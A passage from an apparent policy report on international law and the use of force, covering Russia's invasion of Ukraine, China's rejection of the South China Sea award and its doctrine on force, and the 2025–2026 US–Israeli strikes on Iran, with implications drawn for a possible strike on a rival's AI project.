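| Ukraine, 2022: defending two new "republics" | Rescuing and later recognising Kosovo | Western states recognised Kosovo nine years after the bombing, not three days before it |
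| Ukraine, 2022: stopping a future threat | The American strategy of 2002 | The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm, but had made no such demand of Ukraine |

### Sovereignty for great powers

Russia has not adopted the Western arguments as general rules. It still rejects humanitarian intervention, and it condemned the American, British and French strikes on Syria in 2018. Forcese (2022), in *Legal Trolling*, describes Russia as a traditionalist in distant regions, where it insists that states need the Security Council's authorisation to use force. That position suits Russia because it can veto any authorisation the United States seeks. Near its own borders, Russia relies on self-defence, which requires no authorisation.

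*Russia and the post-2014 international legal order* (2017), by the Oxford scholar Roy Allison, describes the former Soviet republics as a region where Russia claims special entitlements. The idea has Soviet roots. After invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, Leonid Brezhnev's government argued that sovereignty did not entitle a socialist country to leave the socialist camp.

Nußberger and Mälksoo (2023), in *International Law à la russe*, argue that Russia sees itself as a "historical great power" with absolute sovereignty, and is trying to build its own regional legal order instead of accepting rules that bind all states equally. In this view, a country is fully sovereign only if it is strong enough to act independently. Putin has called Ukraine a "colony with a puppet regime", which implies that its government has no right to choose its own allies. Under the UN Charter, by contrast, all members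 are equally sovereign.

American officials have also claimed regional exceptions, as Schlei did for the Americas in 1962. But Schlei was arguing about missiles in Cuba, whereas Putin has questioned whether Ukraine is a real state.

Russia probably does not want its regional exception to become a general rule, because other powers could then use it. In *Russian Revisionism, Legal Discourse and the ‘Rules-Based’ International Order*, Allison (2020) examined Russia's legal arguments over Ukraine and Syria from 2014 to 2019. He found little sign of a sustained effort to change the law, and concluded that Moscow used legal language as a tool of policy.

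Russian lawyers have done little to challenge Russia's use of Western precedents. Issaeva (2017), in *Quarter of a Century on from the Soviet Era*, found almost no Russian international lawyers willing to call the annexation of Crimea even questionable. Koh's theory depends on lawyers and officials who can object to a leader's plan, so it gives little reason to expect restraint from Russia.

### How other states voted, and why

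On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring its aggression. Eleven members voted for it, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The Council then used the Uniting for Peace procedure to send the matter to the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly condemned the invasion as a breach of Article 2(4) by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. In 2014 only 100 states had supported the Assembly's resolution rejecting the Crimean referendum.

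Corten and Koutroulis read dozens of governments' statements and found that only Syria had clearly endorsed Russia's legal argument. The other states that refused to condemn the invasion gave a mixture of reasons:

- Bangladesh abstained but said that states must obey the ban on force "in all circumstances".
- Iran abstained partly because it thought only the Security Council could decide that an act was aggression.
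- Cuba abstained and blamed NATO's expansion for threatening Russia.
- Bolivia abstained while condemning unilateral invasions in general, listing Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya alongside Ukraine.
- Eritrea voted against the resolution and objected to sanctions and outside involvement.
- China and India abstained and said that states should respect one another's sovereignty, without saying whether Russia had done so.

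Of the 35 states that abstained, 21 did not explain their vote.

Corten and Koutroulis conclude that the war left the ban on force intact. They rely on the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it, and that a new exception can change the law only if other states accept it. Their argument is persuasive about what the law is, but a rule can remain law and still fail to restrain the next government that wants to break it.

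The General Assembly majority against Russia's invasion held for a year. In October 2022, 143 states condemned Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, and in February 2023, 141 called on Russia to withdraw. But in February 2025 only 93 supported a Ukrainian resolution, with 18 against and 65 abstaining. The United States voted against it because President Trump's administration wanted a deal with Russia. Some of the states that abstained may have wanted to give negotiations with Russia a chance. The invasion was as illegal in 2025 as in 2022, so the drop in support reflects politics more than law.

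In September 2026, 51 states joined a statement on Ukraine before a Security Council meeting, 11 more than a year earlier, according to *51 из 193 государств* (Кондратьева 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti. The United States did not join. A joint statement usually attracts fewer states than a vote, so the figure does not mean that only 51 countries still oppose the invasion.

### Whether Western precedents mattered

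One view is that the Western interventions in Kosovo and Iraq made it easier for Russia to go to war, because they weakened the ban on force and made Western objections look hypocritical. The other is that Russia would have attacked anyway and copied Western justifications. Both views predict that Putin would quote Western governments, so his quotations don't show which is right.

Records of Russian planning could show whether the precedents of Kosovo and Iraq influenced Russia's decisions to invade. The precedents were part of a decision if officials argued beforehand that they would make other states less willing to punish Russia. They probably were not if leaders had already decided to invade and then asked lawyers for a justification. Those records remain closed, but Allison thinks Putin had prepared to attack Ukraine well before February 2022 and that the Foreign Ministry then had to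 find legal claims to fit.

Russia's handling of its genocide claim also suggests that it was borrowing from Western precedents. Putin said in February 2022 that the invasion would protect people from genocide. When Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, Russia told the International Court of Justice that the invasion's legal basis was self-defence and was unrelated to the convention.

History also supports the second view. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, long before Kosovo or Iraq could serve as an example. Russia also went further than the Western precedents by annexing territory. If it had been relying on them to limit its punishment, it would have had good reason to set up client states instead, as it had done in Georgia.

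The war in Georgia gives the first view some support, since it followed soon after the recognition of Kosovo, which Russia had warned would set a precedent. But in April 2008 NATO had also promised Georgia and Ukraine that they would one day become members, which gave Russia a strategic reason to act that year regardless of Kosovo's independence.

The precedents probably had more effect on how other countries responded. Allison writes that Russia's comparisons with Kosovo and Iraq had some success with non-Western audiences, especially those angered by the turmoil in Iraq. Bolivia's statement fits this. The size of the effect is hard to judge because many of the states that refused to impose sanctions also bought Russian weapons, fuel or grain. A better test would compare states with similar ties to Russia but different experiences of Western intervention. If those with worse experiences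 were consistently less willing to punish Russia, the precedents would be part of the explanation.

An American attack on a Chinese AI project would therefore be unlikely to lead Russia or China to launch an attack they had no other motive for. But if either did attack, the United States would find it harder to persuade undecided governments to punish the attacker.

### What the invasion cost Russia

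The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others cut major Russian banks off from much of the world's financial system, banned exports of advanced technology and restricted purchases of Russian oil and gas. The EU had adopted 19 packages of sanctions by October 2025. The same governments also sanctioned Belarus, which let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory. Allies asked to provide bases for a strike on AI would have to consider the risk of sanctions too.

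Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear held €204 billion in frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to Мамаев (2026), *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*. The assets had earned €3.6 billion in interest in nine months, and the European Commission had received about €8 billion of such income since 2024.

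Although EU governments accuse Russia of breaking the Charter, the EU has not confiscated the assets themselves, partly because international law generally protects a foreign central bank's property. In Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026), Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that the company could not survive a unilateral confiscation. She also said international investors were losing confidence in the rule of law in the EU.

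On 16 March 2022 the International Court of Justice voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 the court decided that the Genocide Convention did not give it jurisdiction over Russia's use of force, so it could not rule on the legality of the invasion in that case.

The economic damage was smaller than many Western officials had expected. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1 per cent in 2022, then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, largely because of military spending. Growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025. Trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024, then fell in 2025. India bought very little Russian oil before the war but came to get more than a third of its imported oil from Russia.

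### Which costs depended on the law

Of the consequences Russia faced for invading Ukraine, the General Assembly's condemnation depended most directly on the invasion's illegality, since the Assembly condemned Russia for violating Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. It was also among the easiest for Russia to ignore. Russia's battlefield losses were the most serious consequence and depended least on the invasion's illegality. Ukrainians would have fought back even if the Charter had not prohibited the invasion, although the law helped their allies, because collective self-defence allows other states to arm the victim of an attack.

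International law only partly explains the sanctions on Russia. The United States and its European allies had other strong reasons to weaken Russia, and no state had imposed sanctions on the United States or Britain over Iraq, so illegality alone was clearly not enough to bring sanctions. But the illegality of Russia's invasion gave governments a legal argument for measures, such as freezing its central bank's reserves, that might otherwise have broken their own obligations to Russia. Lawyers call such measures countermeasures and disagree about whether states other than the victim may take them.

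Singapore provides better evidence that the law mattered. It is far from Ukraine and rarely imposes sanctions without the Security Council's approval, but it restricted exports and banking in 2022 after Russia's veto. Its ministers said a small country could not accept that a stronger neighbour might invade it at will, so Singapore had a self-interested reason to defend the rule itself. Few other countries outside the Western alliances did the same, so such reactions did little additional harm to Russia.

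These penalties did not deter the invasion, partly because the Russian government did not foresee them. The penalties for annexing Crimea had been modest, and the government seems to have expected to defeat Ukraine quickly. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March 2022 that nobody had predicted the freezing of Russia's reserves.

Putin may also have wanted Ukraine enough to accept the punishment. Allison found that most of Russia's self-defence claims were expedient, but its leaders seemed to have come to believe in their claim to "historic Russian regions". In Guzman's terms, the expected gain would then have been too large for the loss of reputation to change his decision.

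Deciding whether to end the war is different from deciding whether to start it, because Russia has already suffered many of the losses and withdrawing would not recover them. Withdrawing might not release its frozen reserves either, because Ukraine and its allies want Russia to pay for the damage. China and India also buy much of what Russia used to sell to Europe.

A government planning to strike a rival's AI project could draw a more cautious lesson from 2022, when Russia suffered sanctions it had not expected. But most of those sanctions came from states that already saw Russia as a threat, and years of fighting kept up the pressure to add more. A strike on data centres might draw fewer, because it could be over in a night and many of the attacker's allies might privately be relieved that it had worked.

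## China's doctrine on force and its rejection of the South China Sea ruling

China abstained when the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although it reads the UN Charter more strictly than any Western power does. It has also rejected for ten years an international tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Because that ruling concerned the law of the sea, China's rejection of it is only indirect evidence of how China would treat the ban on force in Article 2(4). But it does show how China responds to losing a case, which is relevant here because China is the most likely target of an American strike on AI and might also carry out a strike itself.

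### What the tribunal decided

China claims rights over most of the South China Sea and marks this claim on maps with a "nine-dash line". In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef where Filipinos had long fished. In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty that both countries have joined. The treaty lets a coastal state control fishing and drilling in an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles.

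According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016), the Philippines made 15 requests. It asked whether China's "historic rights" inside the nine-dash line had any legal basis, and which reefs and islands could generate maritime zones. It also asked the tribunal to find that China had broken the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by blocking Filipino fishermen and building artificial islands, and had made the dispute worse while the case continued.

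China refused to take part in the arbitration. Under the treaty, a party's absence does not stop a case, and a tribunal decides any dispute about its own jurisdiction. The five arbitrators still had to satisfy themselves that the claims were well founded, so they treated China's public position paper as an objection, appointed their own experts and obtained old surveys from British and French archives.

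China argued that the case was really about who owned the islands, which the treaty does not cover, or about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. The tribunal answered that it could decide what zone a rock generates without deciding who owns the rock or where two zones meet. China also said the two countries had agreed to negotiate, but the tribunal found that their 2002 declaration was political and not binding.

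China's 2006 exclusions also covered military activities. The tribunal therefore declined to rule on a stand-off at Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a grounded navy ship. It did rule on the artificial islands, because China had repeatedly said they were not military. China lost a possible defence by giving those assurances, which is similar to Goodman's argument that a public pretext can constrain the government that uses it.

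On 12 July 2016 the tribunal unanimously found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources beyond what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows. It ruled that none of the Spratly Islands could generate an exclusive economic zone, so China had no zone there to overlap with the Philippine one. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building on Mischief Reef, and had severely damaged coral reefs. The tribunal did not decide who owns any island, and it held that both Chinese and Filipino fishermen have traditional fishing rights at Scarborough Shoal.

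Some of the criticism of the award is reasonable. Gupta (2021), in *The South China Sea Arbitration Award Five Years Later*, objects that the tribunal in effect tested whether an island had ever sustained people, when the treaty's test is whether it can. But Gupta calls the finding on the nine-dash line "unimpeachable".

China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2016), issued the same day as the award, declared it "null and void", repeated China's objections to jurisdiction, and promised that China would keep abiding by international law. China therefore rejected the tribunal while accepting the treaty. That position is difficult to defend because the treaty gives the tribunal the final decision on jurisdiction.

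### Defiance and adjustment since 2016

Rodrigo Duterte, who became president of the Philippines days before the ruling, set it aside in the hope of better relations with China. Three years later *Failing or Incomplete*, a report card by a Washington research project called the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, found that China was complying with 2 of 11 parts of the ruling. China had let Filipino boats fish outside the reef at Scarborough, and it had stopped building islands in the Spratlys. Neither change owed much to the law, since the fishing access was apparently a gesture to Duterte and China had run out of room for new landfill.

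In 2018 China and the Philippines signed a memorandum on joint oil and gas exploitation, with terms that implicitly recognised Philippine rights. Gupta thinks China would never have conceded this if the tribunal had not ruled so heavily against it. But the talks collapsed in 2022 without a contract, and in the meantime Chinese ships had surveyed the continental shelves of Vietnam and Malaysia, where the award's reasoning also applies.

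Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, revived the award and expanded military co-operation with the United States. Chinese conduct has since become much more aggressive:

| Issue | Under Duterte | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino fishing at Scarborough | Allowed outside the reef | Chinese forces drive boats away |
| Oil and gas | Memorandum on joint development | No agreement |
| Building at Scarborough | None | Buoys and a temporary platform, but no permanent structure |
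| The award itself | China rejects it | China still rejects it |

*A decade after historic ruling, Filipino fishermen say China drove them away* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese forces have used water cannon and cut anchor lines. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026) counts 933 ship-days (one ship present for one day) of Chinese coast guard patrols at Scarborough Shoal in the first half of 2026, compared with 516 in all of 2024.

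*Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang, 2026) reports that Chinese and Philippine personnel came to blows there in July 2026. Four days later Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine vessels in the third confrontation that week, according to *Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew* (Watson, Wright and colleagues, 2026). On 5 December the Chinese coast guard used water cannon again near the Pratas Islands. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026), cited China's own coast guard law as authority.

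There are signs that China has quietly adjusted to the ruling. Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* cites the baselines that China announced at Scarborough Shoal in 2024, the lines from which a state measures its maritime zones. China had previously drawn baselines around whole groups of islands, a method for which the tribunal found no legal basis, but this time it drew them around the shoal alone. This is a real change in legal method, but China gave up nothing by making it, because the tribunal had left ownership of the shoal open and the baselines strengthened China's claim to it.

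China also removed the floating platform from Scarborough in June 2026, after a Philippine protest, and has not built anything permanent there. The award may have contributed to this restraint, but fear of American involvement explains it equally well, since the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. China's behaviour has tracked its relations with Manila more closely than the award, which has not changed since 2016.

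Do Thanh Hai, a scholar at Vietnam's Diplomatic Academy, argues in the National Maritime Foundation's *The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed* that defying the ruling has hurt China. In Do's view, defiance helped the Philippines win outside support and forced China to patrol constantly to prove its control. Do concedes that Philippine politics and rivalry between the United States and China also explain the resistance China has faced.

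On the tenth anniversary of the South China Sea award, 14 governments called it final and binding (*10 years after Philippines' arbitral win, 14 nations back award*, 2026). China's ambassador in Manila called it "thoroughly illegal" (Chen, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*, 2026). No government has imposed broad sanctions on China for ignoring the award.

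### Whether great powers ever obey such rulings

The day before the award, Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016) that China would reject the ruling, and argued that it would be following well-established precedent. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* quotes his central claim that no permanent member of the Security Council has ever accepted a ruling that, in its view, infringed its sovereignty or national security interests.

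The American reaction to the Nicaragua judgment supports him. The United States also denied the court's jurisdiction and continued its conduct, and in both cases a new government in the smaller country dropped the matter to improve relations. But the United States argued its case on jurisdiction before withdrawing from the proceedings, and then ended its general acceptance of the court's authority. China never appeared, but it has stayed in the law of the sea treaty, so another neighbour could still sue it. China has not needed its Security Council veto, because the treaty does not give the winner a way to take the ruling to the Council, as Nicaragua could with its judgment.

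The National Interest objects that Allison makes defiance look normal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Hague Tribunal's South China Sea Ruling* notes that some maritime lawyers see a record of great powers complying even with verdicts they first contested. Several cases fit that description:

- France boycotted a case that Australia and New Zealand brought over its nuclear tests in the Pacific and ignored the court's interim order. In 1974 it announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and moved its tests underground.
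- Russia refused to take part in an arbitration over its seizure of a Greenpeace ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, in 2013. In 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the dispute.
- Britain rejected a 2019 advisory opinion that it should give up the Chagos Islands. In 2025 it signed a treaty to hand them to Mauritius, while keeping the military base on Diego Garcia.

These cases show that a great power may accept a ruling years later, particularly if it can keep what it values most. Allison could still argue that none of the three states gave up a vital interest. But his claim has the same weakness as Muharemović's, because both treat a government's refusal to comply as proof that its vital interests were at stake.

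### What China says about force

China's stated doctrine would forbid a preventive strike on AI. The American law professor Julian Ku concluded in the Hoover Institution's *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum* that China reads the UN Charter's limits on force strictly, with no exception for humanitarian intervention and only a narrow one for self-defence. When the UN debated reform in 2005, China opposed any amendment or reinterpretation of Article 51. It wrote in its position paper that states may use force without Security Council authorization only in self-defence against an armed attack, and that the Council should judge whether an "urgent threat" exists. This position leaves almost no room for anticipatory self-defence, and even less for a strike on an AI model still in development.

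China's doctrine suits a state with a veto on the Security Council, as does Russia's insistence that the Council authorise force in distant regions. China also remembers foreign invasions and unequal treaties, so its attachment to sovereignty is probably sincere as well as useful.

*The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2016), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, condemned "unilateral military interventions" and insisted that all means of settling disputes must rest on consent. The two countries signed it less than three weeks before the South China Sea award. According to the American Society of International Law, one analysis called it a "defensive political document" meant to answer criticism of both countries, including over Crimea and the South China Sea.

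The two governments issued a longer version in May 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) condemns only interventions "not based on individual or collective self-defense" or on a Chapter VII resolution. The Charter already contains these exceptions, but the 2016 text did not state them. Russia invaded Ukraine between the two texts and claimed collective self-defence, so the new wording lets both governments condemn intervention without condemning the war as Russia describes it. The declaration also says that AI systems should be based on international law, particularly the Charter.

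China is much less clear about cyber operations. It accepts that the Charter applies to them, but EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, finds it reluctant to say how. China has said that how self-defence law applies remains unclear without an international consensus, and has warned that stressing the law of war could turn cyberspace into a "new battlefield". This position limits the right of a stronger cyber power, such as the United States, to respond to a hack with missile strikes. Ku expected China to use its strict reading to rally other countries against American cyber operations.

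### Where China's practice departs from its doctrine

In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam with more than 200,000 troops, then withdrew after a month. It called the war a "self-defensive counterattack" and cited hundreds of Vietnamese border provocations. The clashes were real but hardly required an invasion on that scale. Vietnam had allied itself with the Soviet Union and overthrown China's ally in Cambodia, and Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, had told President Carter that Vietnam needed a lesson. The episode suggests that a strict rule on self-defence does little to restrain a government that can describe its attack as a response.

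China's military doctrine also leaves room to strike first. Under "active defence", China promises not to attack unless attacked. But *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by the army's Academy of Military Science, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. If an opponent has already violated China's sovereignty politically, China may fire first on the battlefield and still regard itself as the defender.

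The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 does not invoke the UN Charter. It requires "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". The last condition can be met without an attack on China. Beijing sees no conflict with Article 2(4) of the Charter, which prohibits force in "international relations", because it regards Taiwan as a Chinese province.

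In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a finding would let Japanese forces fight. China's embassy in Tokyo responded on social media by citing the UN Charter's "enemy state" clauses, written in 1945 about the losers of the Second World War. The embassy said the clauses allowed China to take direct military action without Security Council authorisation if Japan took steps towards renewed aggression.

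The embassy's argument is very weak. Article 53 refers to action under regional arrangements, and only until the UN takes over responsibility for preventing further aggression by a former enemy state. Japan's foreign ministry pointed out that China had voted in 1995 for a General Assembly resolution calling the clauses obsolete. In a letter to the Secretary-General, China's UN ambassador made the more conventional claim that Japanese armed intervention over Taiwan would be aggression and that China would exercise its right of self-defence. Still, the embassy's post shows Chinese officials trying to use an exception that would require neither an armed attack nor a Security Council vote.

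### What Beijing could say about sabotage

If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre, China could claim self-defence under its existing doctrine. It might still choose not to fight, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, and China demanded an apology and compensation and suspended military talks.

Cyber sabotage would be more awkward for China. Beijing could call it a violation of sovereignty, as it does with foreign hacking, and impose sanctions or bring criminal charges. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time, but did not claim a right to use force. If sabotage wrecked a major AI project, China could argue that the damage made it an armed attack. It has never ruled out that position, but it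 has resisted the argument when others made it.

An open Chinese strike on an AI project in the United States would be much harder to justify. China has said that the Security Council should judge urgent threats, so it could not easily claim the right to judge one alone. The precedent of 1979 suggests that China would look for earlier American acts, such as hacking or military help for Taiwan, and call its strike a counterattack. Its existing arguments would fit a strike on Taiwan far better, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China could set back American AI by destroying the factories there and describe the attack as an internal matter.

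China could also sabotage an American project secretly and deny it. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in US energy, water and transport networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis, and China denied the accusation. A government that denies an operation does not have to reconcile it with its doctrine, so China's strict reading of the Charter would do less to discourage a covert cyberattack than an open strike.

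## The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice within nine months, partly to stop its nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence agencies reported early in 2025 that Iran's leaders had not decided to build one. These attacks are the most recent use of force by a great power against a technology its enemy had not finished developing. Iran has neither a nuclear deterrent nor a Security Council veto, so it was a much easier target than China would be.

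### What the two operations hit

On 13 June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear plants and military sites and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American stealth bombers dropped bunker-buster bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz (Galbraith, *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, 2025). Missiles from a submarine hit a third site, Isfahan. President Trump said that the main plants had been "obliterated", but other assessments suggested that Iran could recover within months. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed.

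The second attack was far larger. On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a campaign against Iran's missiles, navy, military industry and what remained of its nuclear programme. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and American bases, and at airports, ports, hotels and data centres in Gulf states. It also obstructed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire on 8 April paused the war.

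### Four American explanations

In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, with the stated objective of destroying Iran's "nuclear enrichment capacity". Galbraith points out that this justification was no stronger than Israel's own claim of self-defence. Israel had cited Iran's missile attacks of 2024 and an "ongoing armed conflict", but it had also said that it was acting in the last window of opportunity to keep Iran from getting a bomb.

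Iran's Mission to the United Nations answered in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025). It cited the Nicaragua judgment and the Security Council's condemnation of the Osirak raid, and noted that Israel had attacked two days before the next scheduled round of nuclear talks.

After the second attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio offered a different argument. On 2 March 2026 he said that the United States had known Iran would retaliate against American forces if anyone attacked it, and had believed that Israel was going to attack. "We were not going to sit there and absorb a blow before we responded," he said.

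The Israeli law professor Eliav Lieblich rejected Rubio's claim in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). Ordinary pre-emption requires a prediction about one state, but Rubio's version required predicting both that Israel would attack and that Iran would then hit the Americans. Lieblich accepted that a state with no part in the first attack might, in theory, act against such a threat. But a state that is helping the first attacker can remove the danger by withdrawing its help, so it has no need to use force. The United States had planned the operation with Israel for months and supplied the intelligence used to kill Khamenei. Trump also contradicted Rubio, saying "I might have forced Israel's hand", according to Bloomberg's *Rubio Spurs Backlash With Latest Rationale for Attacks on Iran*.

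The formal U.S. report to the Security Council, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), does not include Rubio's argument. In it, the United States now claimed to be defending itself as well as Israel, and called the campaign "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" it had reported in June. It still mentioned imminence, but said that any judgement of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

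Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, gave the fullest version on 21 April, in the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the United States, Israel and Iran had already been at war since at least June 2025, and that the ceasefire had only interrupted the fighting. He also said that Israel had asked for American help. The Nicaragua judgment requires such a request, but the two letters had not mentioned one.

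Although Rubinstein did not rely on imminence, he defended a loose version of it in a footnote. He wrote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come before it obtained the weapon. This argument is close to the preventive theory the United States rejected after the Osirak raid. A lawyer defending a strike on AI could quote the footnote, but would have to explain why it covers China, which, unlike Iran, has not spent decades calling for the destruction of the United States.

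### How a continuing conflict replaces an imminent attack

Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, American law professors, had made a similar case in March in JINSA's *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America’s*. They accepted that the government might struggle to prove an imminent nuclear threat without releasing secret intelligence, and thought it had a better argument available:

1. Iran had attacked Americans for years, directly and through armed groups. US intelligence counted at least 190 attacks on American forces between October 2023 and November 2024 that Iran's military had helped to bring about.
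2. Those attacks gave the United States a right of self-defence, which continues until Iran is unable or unwilling to attack again.
3. While the right continues, the United States may choose when and where to strike. It does not have to wait for the next attack.

In wars between states, a government often doesn't have to justify each attack separately. During the Second World War, nobody expected the Allies to show that Germany was about to attack before each bombing raid. If this theory applies to Iran, a government needs evidence of earlier attacks instead of evidence of what Iran was planning in February 2026. Evidence of earlier attacks is easier to find, and the government's critics have to show that the conflict had ended.

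Borrowing from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Rubinstein argued that a conflict is over only when military operations have ended so conclusively that fighting is unlikely to resume. Two enemies who distrust each other and keep rearming may never meet this standard. By this test, the right to use force remained intact through failed negotiations and an eight-month ceasefire.

Charles Dunlap, a retired American military lawyer, defended the war on several grounds in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He cited the "accumulation of events" doctrine, under which a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack. He also argued that Iran posed an imminent threat in the newer, contextual sense that officials had developed for terrorism. To support this, he quoted Rubio's warning that within about 18 months Iran would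 cross a "line of immunity" by having so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it.

The continuing-conflict theory rests on a sensible idea, that a state under repeated attack should not lose its right of self-defence whenever the attacker pauses. But it is hard to decide how long a pause can last and who started the conflict.

### The case against the theory

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argued in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the theory confuses the law on how to fight with the law on when states may use force. The law on how to fight applies whenever an armed conflict exists, because it is meant to protect people on both sides. The threshold for an armed conflict is very low, and the capture of a single soldier may meet it. But the existence of a conflict does not show that either side was entitled to start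 or resume it. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make the 2022 invasion lawful.

Writing on the subject again in Just Security after Rubinstein's memorandum appeared, Finucane noted that the Red Cross, the source of Rubinstein's test, deliberately takes no position on who may lawfully go to war. Rubinstein had also relied on a speech by Brian Egan, an earlier Legal Adviser, who said that a state need not reassess imminence before each action in an ongoing conflict. Rubinstein extended Egan's point, which covered only imminence in conflicts with armed groups, to conflicts with states and to necessity and proportionality.

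The memorandum is also vague about when the conflict began. It mentions attacks on Americans since 2019, missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and the fighting of June 2025. Each has problems as a starting point. Finucane objected that Rubinstein had not shown that most of the attacks by armed groups were legally attributable to Iran, and that Iran's missile attacks of 2024 had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials and allies. Israel and the United States struck first in June 2025, so if the conflict began then, they justified their second attack by citing a conflict that their first attack had started.

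It is just as doubtful whether the conflict was still going on in February 2026. Rubinstein wrote that none of the parties had declared an end to hostilities. But Trump had announced the war's "Official END" in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed it among eight wars the President had ended.

Finucane's most important objection was that the attack did not meet the requirement of necessity, because the Omani mediators said technical talks on the nuclear programme were due to continue the following week. Rubinstein replied that a state does not lose its right of self-defence by trying to negotiate. That is true, but Rubinstein was assuming that the right already existed.

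Some scholars sympathetic to Israel were also unconvinced by the case for the 2026 attack. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D’Alessandra, 2026) quotes the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had treated the nuclear danger as an important consideration in favour of the June 2025 strikes. They found the 2026 attack harder to justify because a ceasefire had intervened and the earlier bombing had set back the nuclear programme.

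On 2 April more than 100 American-based specialists signed a letter, published in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), calling the attack a clear violation of the Charter. They saw no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack. Harold Koh signed the letter, although Dunlap had quoted his broad view of self-defence in support of the war. So even a lawyer who thinks that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence may reject the continuing-conflict theory as applied to Iran.

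The critics have the stronger legal case, mainly because the theory would let a government invoke a right of self-defence years after it arose. The theory would be especially dangerous in a contest over AI. The United States and China have accused each other of hacking for years, and either could describe the hacks as an ongoing conflict. That claim would be weak while the hacks destroyed nothing. But if one act of sabotage wrecked a data centre, both governments could claim an open-ended right to strike without having to show that another attack was coming.

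### British bases and the line between attack and defence

The United States met the most legal resistance from allied governments. The British Attorney General, Lord Hermer, already had doubts in June 2025. A British press report, *US request to UK over Iran would have raised legal questions*, quoted an official who had seen the legal advice as saying that Hermer was concerned about Britain "playing any role in this except for defending our allies". In February 2026, Lendon reported for CNN, the prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, refused to let American forces use Fairford or Diego Garcia for a pre-emptive attack on Iran because it could break international law, and the attack went ahead without the bases.

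Starmer changed course on 1 March, after Iran had begun firing at Gulf states and British personnel had come under fire. In a statement published by the UK government (2026), he accepted an American request to use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles before launch. The legal basis was collective self-defence of Gulf states that had asked for help. By 10 March American B-1 bombers were flying from Fairford, according to Drone Wars' *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026).

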